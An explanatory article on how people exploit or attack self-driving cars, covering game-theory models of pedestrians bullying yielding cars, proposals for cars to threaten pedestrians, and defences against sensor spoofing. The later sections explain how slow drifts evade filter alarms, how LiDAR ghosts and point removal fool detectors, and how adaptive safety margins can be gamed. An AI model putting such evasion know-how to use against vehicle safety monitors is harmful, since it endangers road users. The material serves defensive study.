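The European regulation forbids ranking people by their personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, so a car approved under it could not favour the young man for his age. But this would not solve the malicious pedestrian problem. Under the 2022 text, parts of which the European Union amended in 2026, the car should also take account of how vulnerable each road user is, and must not put the lives of people inside it above the lives of those outside. A pedestrian is usually more vulnerable than a passenger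 wearing a seat belt, so the car would still often protect him, and he could still count on that protection. In the United States, NHTSA proposed topics for new guidance in July 2026. They include behaviour after a crash, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists no chapter on choosing between victims.

A more realistic version of the model treats Action O as hard braking, which may hurt the passengers slightly, and the attacker as a prankster. If the harm to the passengers and the prankster's gain are both 0.1, and the other values are the same as in the first situation, the car would have to drive on in only 4.8% of encounters to deter him, since 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.5) = 0.048. But each time it did so to an innocent person, the expected harm would rise from 0.025 to 0.5. Randomness would therefore reduce the total expected harm only if there were at least about nine pranksters for every ten innocent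 people. Risking serious injury to prevent bruises is hard to justify, even if the car rarely does it.

If cars did choose their targets by expected harm, honest people would also have reason to change their behavior. Lin describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one with a helmet because he is more likely to survive. Riders would then have a reason to stop wearing helmets. Drivers might likewise avoid Volvos if self-driving cars chose to hit vehicles known for protecting their occupants.

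### What attackers know and fear

A malicious pedestrian who knows the rule also has to judge *p* and *q* from the kerb, although they depend on the car's speed, its tyres, the road surface and the space beside it. If a wet road lowered *q* from 0.75 to 0.45 in the first situation, protecting the pedestrian would carry a 55% risk of harm instead of 25%. The car would then protect its passengers, and he would face a 50% chance of injury.

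The model also assumes that Action O never injures him. In reality, the car may skid into him or fail to detect him. If it hits him with probability *e* whatever its rule, and otherwise takes Action O, stepping out remains worthwhile until *e* reaches 20%, assuming all the harms and his gain equal 1. At that point, his expected gain of 0.8 × 0.25 equals his expected loss of 0.2. If he minds his own injury ten times as much, a risk of about 2.4% deters him. Ordinary doubt about the car's sensors and brakes may therefore deter most people who value their own safety, without any deliberate randomness.

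This will not deter every attacker. One who pushes a dummy into the road, or who doesn't care whether he lives, has *b* = 0, so the required μ becomes 100% and the car could remove his incentive only by always protecting its passengers. Osório and Pinto discuss attackers with a very large gain, whom only very high levels of uncertainty can deter. They question whether such levels are worthwhile, given how rare these attackers are.

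If the car could recognise malice, it could treat malicious and innocent pedestrians differently. USPTO's *US 12,391,281 B2*, a patent published in August 2025, claims a way to classify pedestrians as adversarial. The method uses who has the right of way, the type of crossing and how long the person takes to cross, and it compares gestures with known adversarial patterns. A patent is not evidence that the method works. Elderly or disabled people, for instance, may also take a long time to cross.

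Rare motives are hard to detect even with a good classifier. Suppose one in a thousand people who step out in front of a car is malicious, and a classifier flags 90% of the malicious people and 5% of everyone else. Then fewer than 2 in 100 of those flagged are malicious. If the car gave flagged people less protection, almost everyone it put at risk would be innocent. The label would be safer to use for decisions that endanger nobody, such as asking a remote assistant to look at the scene.

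After the model appeared, Route Fifty's *AI for self-driving cars doesn’t account for crime* (2020) reported that researchers still complained that the ethics of self-driving cars does not consider people who might use the cars to do something bad. The article also called for vigorous testing in driving simulators. The model seems to have drawn little direct response. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists only two works that cite Osório and Pinto's paper, one on assessing reliability and one on business models, though the index does not cover everything.

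### Changing the rule, the law or the road

Always protecting the passengers removes the incentive to manipulate the car, because an attacker has nothing to gain and risks being hit. Osório and Pinto prove this as a corollary, but point out that the car would sometimes choose the more harmful action. In the first situation, it would do so in every innocent encounter, so the policy would be worthwhile only if malicious encounters were at least as common as innocent ones, whereas randomising at the threshold would be worthwhile if they were at least a third as common. The policy also conflicts with the European rule against subordinating the lives of people outside the car, and with Lin's argument that the occupants should perhaps bear more of the risk because they brought the machine onto public roads.

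Punishment could deter an attacker without changing the car's decisions. The model includes no penalty, although it can easily be extended. If he expects a penalty *L* whenever he steps out, a car that always protects pedestrians no longer gives him an incentive once

*L* ≥ (1 − *q*)*g*.

In the first situation this is 0.25. If he thinks he has an even chance of conviction, a sentence that he minds half as much as the injury would be enough to deter him. The penalty would not harm innocent pedestrians, as long as the courts convicted only the guilty. But intent is hard to prove, even with the record of emergency manoeuvres that the European regulation requires the car to keep. A prosecutor would have a better case against someone who had stepped out several times. No penalty would deter an attacker who expected to die.

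Osório and Pinto's remaining option is to redesign roads so that people have fewer ways to interfere with the cars. Separating people from cars would fit Kerckhoffs's principle, since a published rule is harmless if nobody can get in front of the car. It would also protect people who step out by mistake. Osório and Pinto consider it difficult because cities would need costly changes to their streets and infrastructure, and robotaxis mostly operate on streets shared with pedestrians.

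Slowing down near pedestrians, as in the example of the parked van, achieves part of the same result without rebuilding anything, because a car that can stop in time rarely has to choose between a pedestrian and its passengers. A malicious pedestrian could still make the car stop but could no longer force it off the road.

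## Road users who exploit a car that always yields

Most people who take advantage of a self-driving car that always yields want to cross the road without waiting, not to hurt its passengers. One such crossing does little harm, but if everyone does it, the car may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A pedestrian and a car approaching the same point on a road face a similar choice. The payoffs below are invented and are in seconds, with the pedestrian's listed first. If only one yields, that one loses 5 seconds. If both hesitate, each loses 3. A collision is as bad for each as losing 1,000 seconds.

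| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | −3, −3 | −5, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, −5 | −1,000, −1,000 |

The pedestrian should go only if he expects the car to yield. Once he knows that the car always yields, he goes every time, because he loses nothing by going and 3 seconds by waiting. The car loses 5 seconds each time.

If the car goes with probability *q*, the pedestrian loses an average of 3(1 − *q*) + 5*q* seconds by waiting and 1,000*q* seconds by going. The two are equal when *q* = 3/998, or about 0.3%, so he does better to wait if the car goes slightly more often than that. If both went with this probability, they would collide in about nine of every million encounters, and the car would lose about 3 seconds per encounter instead of 5.

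Being hit by a car is far worse than losing a thousand seconds. If it is as bad as losing a million seconds, which is still only 12 days, the required *q* falls to three in a million. Hardly anyone can tell such a risk from no risk, and a real car may well fail to stop more often than that by accident. People who step out are probably treating the risk as zero, so a threat would deter them only if it were large enough to notice.

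Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied the game to crosswalks. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* reports his argument that pedestrians can cross with impunity if the car can see them and has room to brake, because they know it will not be drunk or distracted. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, he added that people first have to recognise which cars drive themselves. A robotaxi with sensors on its roof is easy to recognise. Mistaking a human-driven car for a self-driving one is more dangerous than the reverse, because a pedestrian may step in front of it expecting it to stop. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations suggesting that differences between the two kinds of car could lead to more crashes while they share the road.

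How badly an always-yielding car gets stuck depends on the number of people. Suppose that *k* pedestrians per second arrive at random at a crossing without traffic lights, that all of them step out at once, and that each blocks the car for *T* seconds. The car's average wait is

(*e*^(*kT*) − 1) / *k* − *T*.

If *T* is 5 seconds and someone arrives every 10 seconds on average, as might happen on a quiet street, the car waits only 1.5 seconds. The wait rises to 17 seconds with an arrival every 2 seconds, and to more than two minutes with one every second, as might happen outside a busy station.

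### Sequential Chicken

People watch each other approach and adjust as they go, rather than making a single choice. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models the encounter as a series of small games called Sequential Chicken. The model divides both paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). The model measures losses in time, so the loss from a collision is the number of seconds someone would give up to avoid it.

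Let *v*(*y*, *x*) be the value of the game when the car is *y* squares and the pedestrian *x* squares from the point where their paths cross. Each choice leads to a smaller game:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| Car fast | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

The software works backwards from the possible endings, in which someone has passed or both have collided, to find the best odds for every position.

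Suppose both players are three squares away, and they collide if they are in the last two squares (numbered 1 and 0) at the same time. If both go fast, they collide at once. If both go slow, they reach square 2 together and collide on the next turn whatever they do. They are safe only if one goes fast and the other slow, and neither knows which the other will choose. When a collision is far worse than a delay, each should slow down with a probability of just under one half, and they collide about half the time. Few encounters should reach this point with the players still tied, because they have several earlier turns in which either can yield, although each is less likely to yield on any one of those turns.

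The car always has some chance of not yielding, which gives the pedestrian a reason to let it pass. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, present this as the solution to the freezing robot problem. They also found that, in the model, whoever has less to lose in a collision has an advantage. Buying a heavy vehicle can then be a rational way to save time, but the advantage disappears once everyone else buys one too.

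Fox and colleagues concluded that if position is the only signal of intent, the best strategies must include some probability of a collision. Their model also leaves out complete stops, because allowing them might mean the game never ends. A real car can stop, sound a horn or show a message, so the result does not prove that it has to hit anyone. But pedestrians can still exploit a car if they know it will always stop at the last second.

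### The 2026 trial

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the model with human subjects and a real self-driving vehicle. The vehicle was a small one-seater limited to 0.2 metres per second, which is less than 1 km/h. To slow the subjects by a similar ratio, the researchers told them to put one foot on each floor tile. Whenever the vehicle and a subject were on course to meet, the software chose full or half speed at random every half second, using the model's probabilities. A passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

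Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each, which produced 572 observations of a conflict. The pedestrian eventually won 57% of them and the vehicle 43%. We can infer little from these shares about who would win on a real street, because the experimenter kept the contests close by moving the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further back after each loss.

The trial is more informative about where people gave way. The probability that a pedestrian had already yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres from the meeting point to almost one at the point itself, following the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. The model fitted poorly in the last metre, where it predicts that people yield about half the time. Nearly all of them yielded there, although few got that close without yielding earlier.

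The curve fitted best when a collision was counted as being as bad as a 3-second delay. Taken literally, this means a person would rather be hit than wait 5 seconds. Soni and Fox point out that a collision at such speeds was very unlikely to hurt, and that the subjects knew someone could intervene. The model also treats a near miss as being as bad as contact, so people may have yielded mainly to avoid getting uncomfortably close. An earlier laboratory study of people walking towards each other also gave about 3 seconds, according to Camara and Fox, while in virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit the subject, the value was close to infinite. The figure evidently depends on how dangerous the encounter seems, so 3 seconds is unsuitable for programming a car for the road.

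The passenger made three emergency stops. The subjects involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the human operator and would have behaved less aggressively without this safeguard. They were exploiting a stop they could rely on, which is the behaviour the model is supposed to prevent.

No group of subjects met a vehicle that always yielded, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The trial supports the model as a description of how people give way at very low speed, but it can't show that an unpredictable vehicle gets through faster than one that always yields.

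### Punishment in the next encounter

A car can also carry its threat over to the next meeting. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, built on a standard idea in game theory, the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses the best reply. A Stackelberg punishment is the policy that

maximises the leader's payoff, subject to the follower's payoff ≤ θ,

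assuming that the follower replies as well as he can. The cap θ sets how severe the punishment is. Without it, the most effective punishment might be to ram the other car or to block it for ever.

One experiment used an online game with a one-lane bridge. A participant drove one car and software drove the other, and whichever car started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the self-driving car backed off the bridge whenever a participant forced their way on. In the other group it also backed off, but in the next round it drove on first and dawdled for 18 seconds, which held the participant's pay to 2 cents. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

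Most people in both groups bullied the car at least once. All 16 who did so in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the punished group. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than two in a thousand experiments. The punishing car also honked, so some of the effect may come from the horn. Cooper and colleagues found that when the car did not honk, people did not understand why it behaved as it did.

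The design made punishment nearly certain, which it would not be in a city. In the simplified game from which the team calculated the policy, the human earned about 12 cents when the car yielded and 10 when it went first. Bullying gained him 2 cents and the punishment cost him 8 to 10, so he would lose by bullying only if the chance of punishment was above roughly one in four or five. On a street he may never meet the same car again, so the whole fleet would have to recognise him, and Camara and Fox note that European data-protection law requires consent for such individual profiles. A car that punishes someone by moving slowly on a bridge also delays everyone behind it.

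### Cones, blockades and bolder cars

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco protested against the spread of robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars, which stopped the cars from moving. In 2024, a woman in a Waymo taxi in the same city filmed two men who stood in front of it and asked for her phone number while the car remained stopped.

The game of Chicken describes neither case well. The activist has walked away by the time the car responds, so a small chance that it will drive on doesn't frighten him. The men in the road wanted the delay that an ordinary pedestrian tries to avoid. A threat meant for people in a hurry would have done nothing about the cone, and the car would have had to drive at the men while they stood still to threaten them.

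Trials have produced some evidence of the ordinary kind of exploitation too. In 2018 the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, which advise on law reform, reported many examples of pedestrians stepping in front of automated vehicles in trials. Some people would not give way even to let a vehicle leave a car park. The commissions did not say how often this happened. A new vehicle attracts people who want to see what it does, so the behaviour might fade as the novelty wears off, or it might become a habit.

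In 2025 Waymo's managers told reporters that they had made the company's cars more assertive, because hesitant cars hold up traffic in a busy city. An assertive car in this sense takes a gap sooner, but is no more willing to hit somebody. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a set of simulated tests, includes a junction where the other driver may be determined to go or ready to brake. Always proceeding leads to collisions with the determined drivers, while always stopping leads to deadlock with those who are ready to brake. The best policy is to tell them apart and take the gap when someone offers it. Another test has a pedestrian who lurches towards the road and stops short, much like the bluffer described earlier.

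The more assertive a car is, the more it depends on correctly predicting what people will do. Waymo's school-bus violations show what can go wrong when a car moves off on a mistaken prediction, although Waymo did not describe the software release behind them as a change in assertiveness.

### How much of a threat is justified

The two law commissions asked the public whether a self-driving car should ever drive towards pedestrians, at the risk of touching and possibly injuring someone who did not move. Charles Fox, who helped to develop Sequential Chicken, supported the idea most strongly. In the responses that the Scottish Law Commission published, he argued that a vehicle makes no progress unless it can credibly threaten to hit people or to impose some other penalty on them. The law firm Mills & Reeve thought it reasonable that people who wrongly step in front of a car should expect some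 risk of injury, as they do now. Sustrans, a charity that promotes walking and cycling, called the idea unacceptable.

Human drivers hit people mostly because they fail to notice them or cannot stop in time. This car would detect the pedestrian and be able to stop but deliberately keep going, which weakens the comparison with today's traffic. The ability to stop also distinguishes the proposal from random choice in an unavoidable crash, where somebody is at risk whatever the car does. In the payoff table, nine collisions per million encounters would save the cars about two million seconds, or 23 days, of waiting. Those numbers are invented, but a company would have to defend some exchange of collisions for saved time, and the people hit could include a child or someone who had misjudged the distance. Camara and Fox themselves call deliberate collisions unethical and warn that the law might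 treat a resulting death as premeditated.

They propose replacing the rare collision with a small, frequent penalty by letting the car come uncomfortably close. Psychologists put the edge of personal space at about 1.2 metres. With the braking figures used for the parked van (a delay of 0.3 seconds, then 7 m/s²), a car doing 5 km/h needs about 0.55 metres to stop, so it can enter that space without slowing and still stop in time. At 10 km/h it needs 1.4 metres, so it would hit anyone who stood still. The penalty is therefore small only at walking pace, and only if the car's perception and brakes work.

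Unlike a bluff, edging forward can work even when everybody knows the car will stop, as long as people dislike having a car that close. But no trial has yet separated the fear of being close to the car from the fear of being hit by it. Some people also cannot step aside quickly, and a car may fail to identify why a group is standing in the road, perhaps around someone who has collapsed. The Freight Transport Association would allow edging forward only among pedestrians who are already moving. This seems a sensible minimum, although the car would still have no way through a deliberate blockade.

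A threat of injury is unnecessary if a milder measure gets most people to move. Those who want to use such a threat should first have to show that milder measures fail, and they have not done so. Respondents suggested audible warnings and recording, and one proposed spraying water, to provoke debate. A warning barely inconveniences the pedestrian. According to Camara and Fox, it is unclear whether the law allows deliberately imposing even small discomforts on the public.

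Recording works better than a threat against blockades, because the offender often stays in front of the cameras. In Britain, obstructing free passage along a highway was already an offence when the commissions reviewed the law. Fines for ordinary crossing are harder to justify, since the pedestrian may have had priority, and their effect is easy to overstate. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) modelled a cyclist who meets a self-driving car at a crossing. Riding across in front of a stopping car was worth 20 to him, and waiting while the car also stopped was worth 3. They found that with a fine of 15, he would wait and the car would go. But they also raised the value of waiting from 3 to 15, because it was now the correct behaviour. With the fine alone, riding across is still worth 5, which is more than the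 3 for waiting. To deter him, the fine would have to exceed 17, or 1,700 if the police caught one rider in a hundred.

Changes to the road do not depend on a threat. Traffic lights let people and cars take turns, and Michieli and Badia also suggest physical barriers at crossings, though both may make people on foot wait longer or walk further. UC Santa Cruz reports that Millard-Ball thinks yielding cars might encourage neighbourhoods built around pedestrians, and a city that wanted this could accept slower cars. Cars can also avoid temporary crowds. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers proposed sending them round large groups of pedestrians. At the busiest crossing in the earlier calculation, any detour of less than two minutes would save the car time without anyone having to move.

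## Detecting manipulation and limiting its effects while driving

Fines and barriers influence the people around a self-driving car, but the car's own software can also look for signs of manipulation and limit the damage as it drives. The available defences offer different guarantees. A consistency check raises an alarm when measurements contradict one another, and its designer can at best limit the rate of false alarms. A certified model gives an answer that no sufficiently small change to its input can alter. Conformal prediction keeps the average error rate below a chosen level. An independent monitor keeps the car's actions safe as long as the monitor's own information is right. Each guarantee depends on an assumption that an attacker will try to break.

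### Comparing measurements with predictions

Many consistency checks compare each new measurement with a prediction, as the Kalman filter does. Zhang and colleagues explain that many attackers cannot control a false measurement precisely or sustain it in every frame, so it soon conflicts with how real objects behave. For example, a parked car does not jump sideways, and a solid object blocks the laser pulses that would otherwise reach the road behind it.

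*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) checks whether the objects that LiDAR software detects match those expected from how everything was moving a moment earlier. A fake car that suddenly appears just ahead fails this check. The paper left attacks that continue over many frames to future work. These are harder to detect because once a fake car has lasted a second, its next position fits its earlier ones. *ADoPT* (2023) applies a similar check to the raw LiDAR points, because perception software can lose small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists when processing the points.

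*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for checking whether an object's movement fits its label. If a pattern makes the software label a car as a person, the object still moves like a car. In real-world tests with displayed and projected patterns, the check detected 96% of attacks on average. It needs a record of the object's movement, so it cannot reveal an object that an attack has hidden completely.

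*VOGUES* checks whether an object's parts behave consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks on average, with a false-positive rate of 3.29%. In its evaluation, adaptive attackers had to mislead the tracker and the check at the same time, which required changes to the image 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. This makes an attack much harder but does not rule it out.

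A check can also use the commands the software has just sent to the wheels. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, run several estimates in parallel, each treating a different sensor as correct. Each estimate predicts the robot's new position from its old position and the commands, corrects the prediction with that sensor's reading, and measures how far the other sensors deviate. The system keeps the estimate whose chosen sensor best fits the robot's motion. It raises an alarm if the deviations are too large to be noise. For a single reading, this is the same test as the Kalman filter's.

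In 20 runs with a small laboratory robot, 11 of them under attack, the system's false-positive rate averaged 0.86% and its false-negative rate 0.97%. It detected sensor attacks after 0.35 seconds on average, even when two of the three sensors gave false readings. A majority vote would have failed if those two had agreed. An attacker who made the false readings fit a plausible motion could still cause the system to identify the wrong sensor as compromised, but Guo and colleagues expect it to raise an alarm as long as one sensor gives true readings. The robot moved at only about 5 centimetres per second, so these error rates are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a car in traffic.

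### False alarms at ten checks a second

If a car runs a check ten times a second and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the car will average one false alarm every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving. A thousand such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would produce 360 false alarms a day. If we assume, for illustration, one real attack in every 100,000 hours of driving, even a check that caught every attack would raise 3,600 false alarms for each real attack.

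The published error rates are much higher than one in a million. At ten checks a second, a rate of 0.86% means a false alarm about every 12 seconds on average. The 3.29% rate in *VOGUES* would mean one about every three seconds if it applied to each check.

To reduce false alarms, designers can require several positive checks in a row. If 1% of checks give a false positive and the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a million, and waiting for the last two adds 0.2 seconds. But a wet lens or a bump in the road can disturb many checks, so the errors may not be independent. If each false positive has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row rises to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, or 2,500 in a million.

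A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger false readings go undetected. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm every 37 seconds on average. Reducing the rate to one in a million readings requires a threshold of about 4.9 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, a false reading can then differ from the prediction by 49 centimetres, instead of 30, without triggering an alarm.

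### Why slow deviations escape

An attacker can cause a larger error by moving the false position slowly than by making a single jump just below the threshold. The filter uses each accepted reading to update its prediction, so the prediction gradually follows the false position.

Suppose the false position moves sideways by 5 centimetres a second, or 0.5 centimetres per check. The filter gives each reading a weight of *K* = 0.1, and no other source corrects its estimate. At each check, the movement adds 0.5 centimetres to the difference between reading and prediction, and the filter removes a tenth of that difference. The difference therefore levels off at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 centimetres. This is half a standard deviation, so it looks like ordinary noise in any single check. After 30 seconds, the estimated position is almost 1.5 metres off.

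Averaging many checks can reveal this. If the noise is independent, the average of 100 differences has a standard deviation of 10 / √100 = 1 centimetre, so a steady difference of 5 centimetres stands out after ten seconds. By then the position is almost half a metre off. The alarm has to tolerate small lasting errors that no attacker caused, such as those from a slightly misaligned sensor or an out-of-date map. If it ignores average differences of up to 2 centimetres, an attacker can shift the position by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 centimetres per check, or 1.2 metres in a minute.

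Guo and colleagues found that a position shift below 2 centimetres did not trigger their alarm. They argued that the damage would not accumulate, because the robot's control system keeps correcting its path. A car can correct its path during a slow drift only if it has a reference that the attacker does not control, such as the painted lane lines.

### Training and certifying the models

Developers can also make the perception networks harder to mislead. In adversarial training, they search for the most harmful small change to each training picture and then adjust the network to answer correctly despite it. If θ stands for the network's weights, the training looks for the θ that minimises

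average over pictures *x* of [max over ‖δ‖ < ε of *J*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), correct label)].

This usually helps against the kind of change used in training, but it proves nothing about other changes.

Training methods can also create weaknesses. *ATLAS* tested nine LiDAR detectors on simulated attacks and found that those with the best ordinary scores tended to be better at finding hidden cars but worse at rejecting ghosts. In the hardest test with a stationary ghost, MSF-8f, a detector that combines eight frames, reported the ghost in 54% of cases, compared with 32% for CenterPoint, an older detector that uses one frame. When the attack removed points across a 60-degree sector, the best detector missed the target in 50% of cases and CenterPoint in 77%. When it removed every point across a 20-degree sector, each of the nine detectors missed the target at least 94% of the time.

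These figures depend on how the benchmark counts success. A reported box must overlap the real or fake car by at least 70%, so a detector that finds a hidden car but places its box badly is counted as missing it. A ghost reported slightly out of place is not counted, although it might still make a car brake.

*ATLAS* attributes the weakness to a common training shortcut. Developers copy a car's points from one recording and paste them into another, often without removing the points that a real car would block. The detectors may learn to accept such objects, which look much like ghosts made with a laser. The evidence is indirect and comes from a memory module that compared each new scan with the space the software expected to be occupied. The module helped one detector find hidden cars but generally made it accept more ghosts.

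Earlier frames gave the detectors limited protection. For a version of CenterPoint that combines four frames, removing the target's points from a single frame raised the miss rate from zero to about 47%, and removing them from all four raised it to about 90%. Once the newest frame was clean again, the miss rate fell to about 15%, although the other three were still corrupted. The detector therefore relied mostly on the newest frame, which is the one an attacker is changing.

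Certification gives a mathematical guarantee. In one method, called randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and takes the most common answer. If at least a share *p* of all such copies would give that answer, and *p* is more than half, no change smaller than

*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, *r* is 0.32. On a picture with 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, this covers a change of 0.001 to every value. A sticker that changes 1,000 of them by 0.5 has a size of 15.8, about 50 times the limit, so the certificate does not apply to it.

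Other certificates cover any change within a small area. The software can classify 200 overlapping vertical strips of a picture separately and choose the answer with the most votes. Suppose the largest patch considered can touch at most 24 strips. An attacker can then switch at most 24 votes from the right answer to a wrong one, which reduces the lead by 48. If 130 strips vote for a stop sign and 60 for a speed limit, the lead is 70 and the patch cannot reverse it. A larger patch, or a second one elsewhere on the sign, could. The certificate guarantees only that the patch cannot change the software's answer, which may already be wrong.

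Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have applied certification to systems that combine several sensors, but many methods for strengthening models still come without proof. Each certificate also covers only changes up to a set size, measured in one way.

### Confidence with a guaranteed error rate

A detector's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.7 are real. *ATLAS* shows that confidence is a poor guide to whether an object is real during an attack. For most detectors and types of ghost, at least a fifth of the reported ghosts had a confidence above 0.7, so discarding detections with low confidence would not have removed them.

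Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin with a guaranteed error rate. Developers collect *n* cases in which they know the true answer, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and sort the software's errors from smallest to largest. For an accepted error rate α, the margin *q* is the error at rank

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 cases and α = 1%, *q* is the 990th smallest error. The error in a new case from the same mix is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among the old ones, and in 990 of them it is no larger than *q*. The margin therefore covers the error at least 99% of the time, regardless of the network's design or the distribution of its errors. If *q* is 1.5 metres, the planner treats a pedestrian measured at 20 metres as if he could be as close as 18.5 metres.

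The guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the old ones, and an attacker creates a case that does not. Even without an attacker, it holds only on average. If 1% of the cases involve heavy rain, the margin could fail in all of them and still hold 99% of the time overall. The guarantee also covers only errors that the developers measured, so a margin calculated from detected pedestrians does not protect a pedestrian the software misses.

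An adaptive version adjusts the accepted error rate while the car drives. This suits predictions of movement, because the car can soon compare them with what happened. If α is the target and α*ₜ* the current setting, the software calculates

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − *missₜ*),

where *missₜ* is 1 if the margin failed and 0 if it held. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, one failure cuts the setting from 1% to about 0.5%, which widens the margin. The setting then needs 99 successes, or about ten seconds at ten predictions a second, to recover. A second failure before then can reduce it to about 0.01%, and with only 999 recorded errors the method can no longer give any finite margin. A pedestrian who keeps making sudden, harmless movements could exploit this to slow the car down. An attacker who controls the later measurements could do the opposite and make failed predictions look correct.

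### Monitors that restrict the planner

A monitor checks each action the planner proposes and replaces any that would break a safety rule. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, proposed the best-known set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes. It can't rule out all crashes, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

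The rule for following another car assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as *B*. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes by at least *b*. If *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

gap = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*𝒻² / (2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

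With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. The table shows how this gap changes with the monitor's information and assumptions.

| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car's speed overestimated by 5 m/s | 26.3 m |
| Front car's speed underestimated by 5 m/s | 51.3 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
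| Front car treated as stationary | 65.4 m |

The proof starts from the fact that no collision has happened as long as the gap is safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake after its response time, and the formula allows enough room for this. The rear car keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument then applies to the next stretch of driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the rule as formal theorems, one for cars travelling in the same direction and one for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

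The proof does not establish that the measured speeds are right. If an attack makes the front car seem 5 m/s faster than it is, the monitor will accept a gap 14 metres too short. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car at only 4 m/s², they will collide at about 38 km/h. A rear car that brakes at 7 m/s² would stop almost 10 metres short of the front car, so a broken guarantee does not always mean a crash. If an attack makes the front car seem slower, the monitor will require 51 metres and brake even when the gap is safe.

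Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to handle sensing errors by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. If each missed an object once in about 32,000 hours, independently of the other, both would miss it in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. An object that misleads the camera and LiDAR together breaks this assumption of independence. The braking limit *B* is also an assumption. If it is set too low, a front car that brakes harder can invalidate the proof, but a very high value would require a gap of nearly 65 metres in ordinary traffic.

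Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, apply the safe-distance formula to a car that can hand its planning to a remote server. The wireless link lengthens the response time, so the car needs a larger gap. When the gap becomes too short for remote planning but is still long enough for the car to switch back safely, the system prepares the onboard planner. If the gap shrinks further, the onboard planner takes over and brakes. They tested the system in simulation and on a real car, and report that it was safer than earlier methods of sharing planning between car and server. The tests covered slow connections but not false measurements, so they do not show that the system would resist an attack on the sensors.

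Zhang and colleagues conclude that monitors on planning and control work best against large or persistent deviations. They can miss a subtle error if every planned action still follows the rules. If a monitor relies on the same perception software as the planner to detect objects, that software's mistakes also affect the monitor.

### Stopping safely when someone wants the car to stop

A car can reach its minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane or by pulling over, and the best choice depends on which information it can still trust. Suppose a car at 50 km/h loses every reliable position source except its inertial sensors, which have a constant error of 0.05 m/s². Slowing at 3.5 m/s² takes about four seconds, during which the position error grows to only 0.4 metres, so the car can probably stop within its lane. If it spent 20 seconds looking for a place to pull over, the error could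 reach 10 metres. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco shows that pulling over after a stop can also be dangerous when the car misperceives its surroundings.

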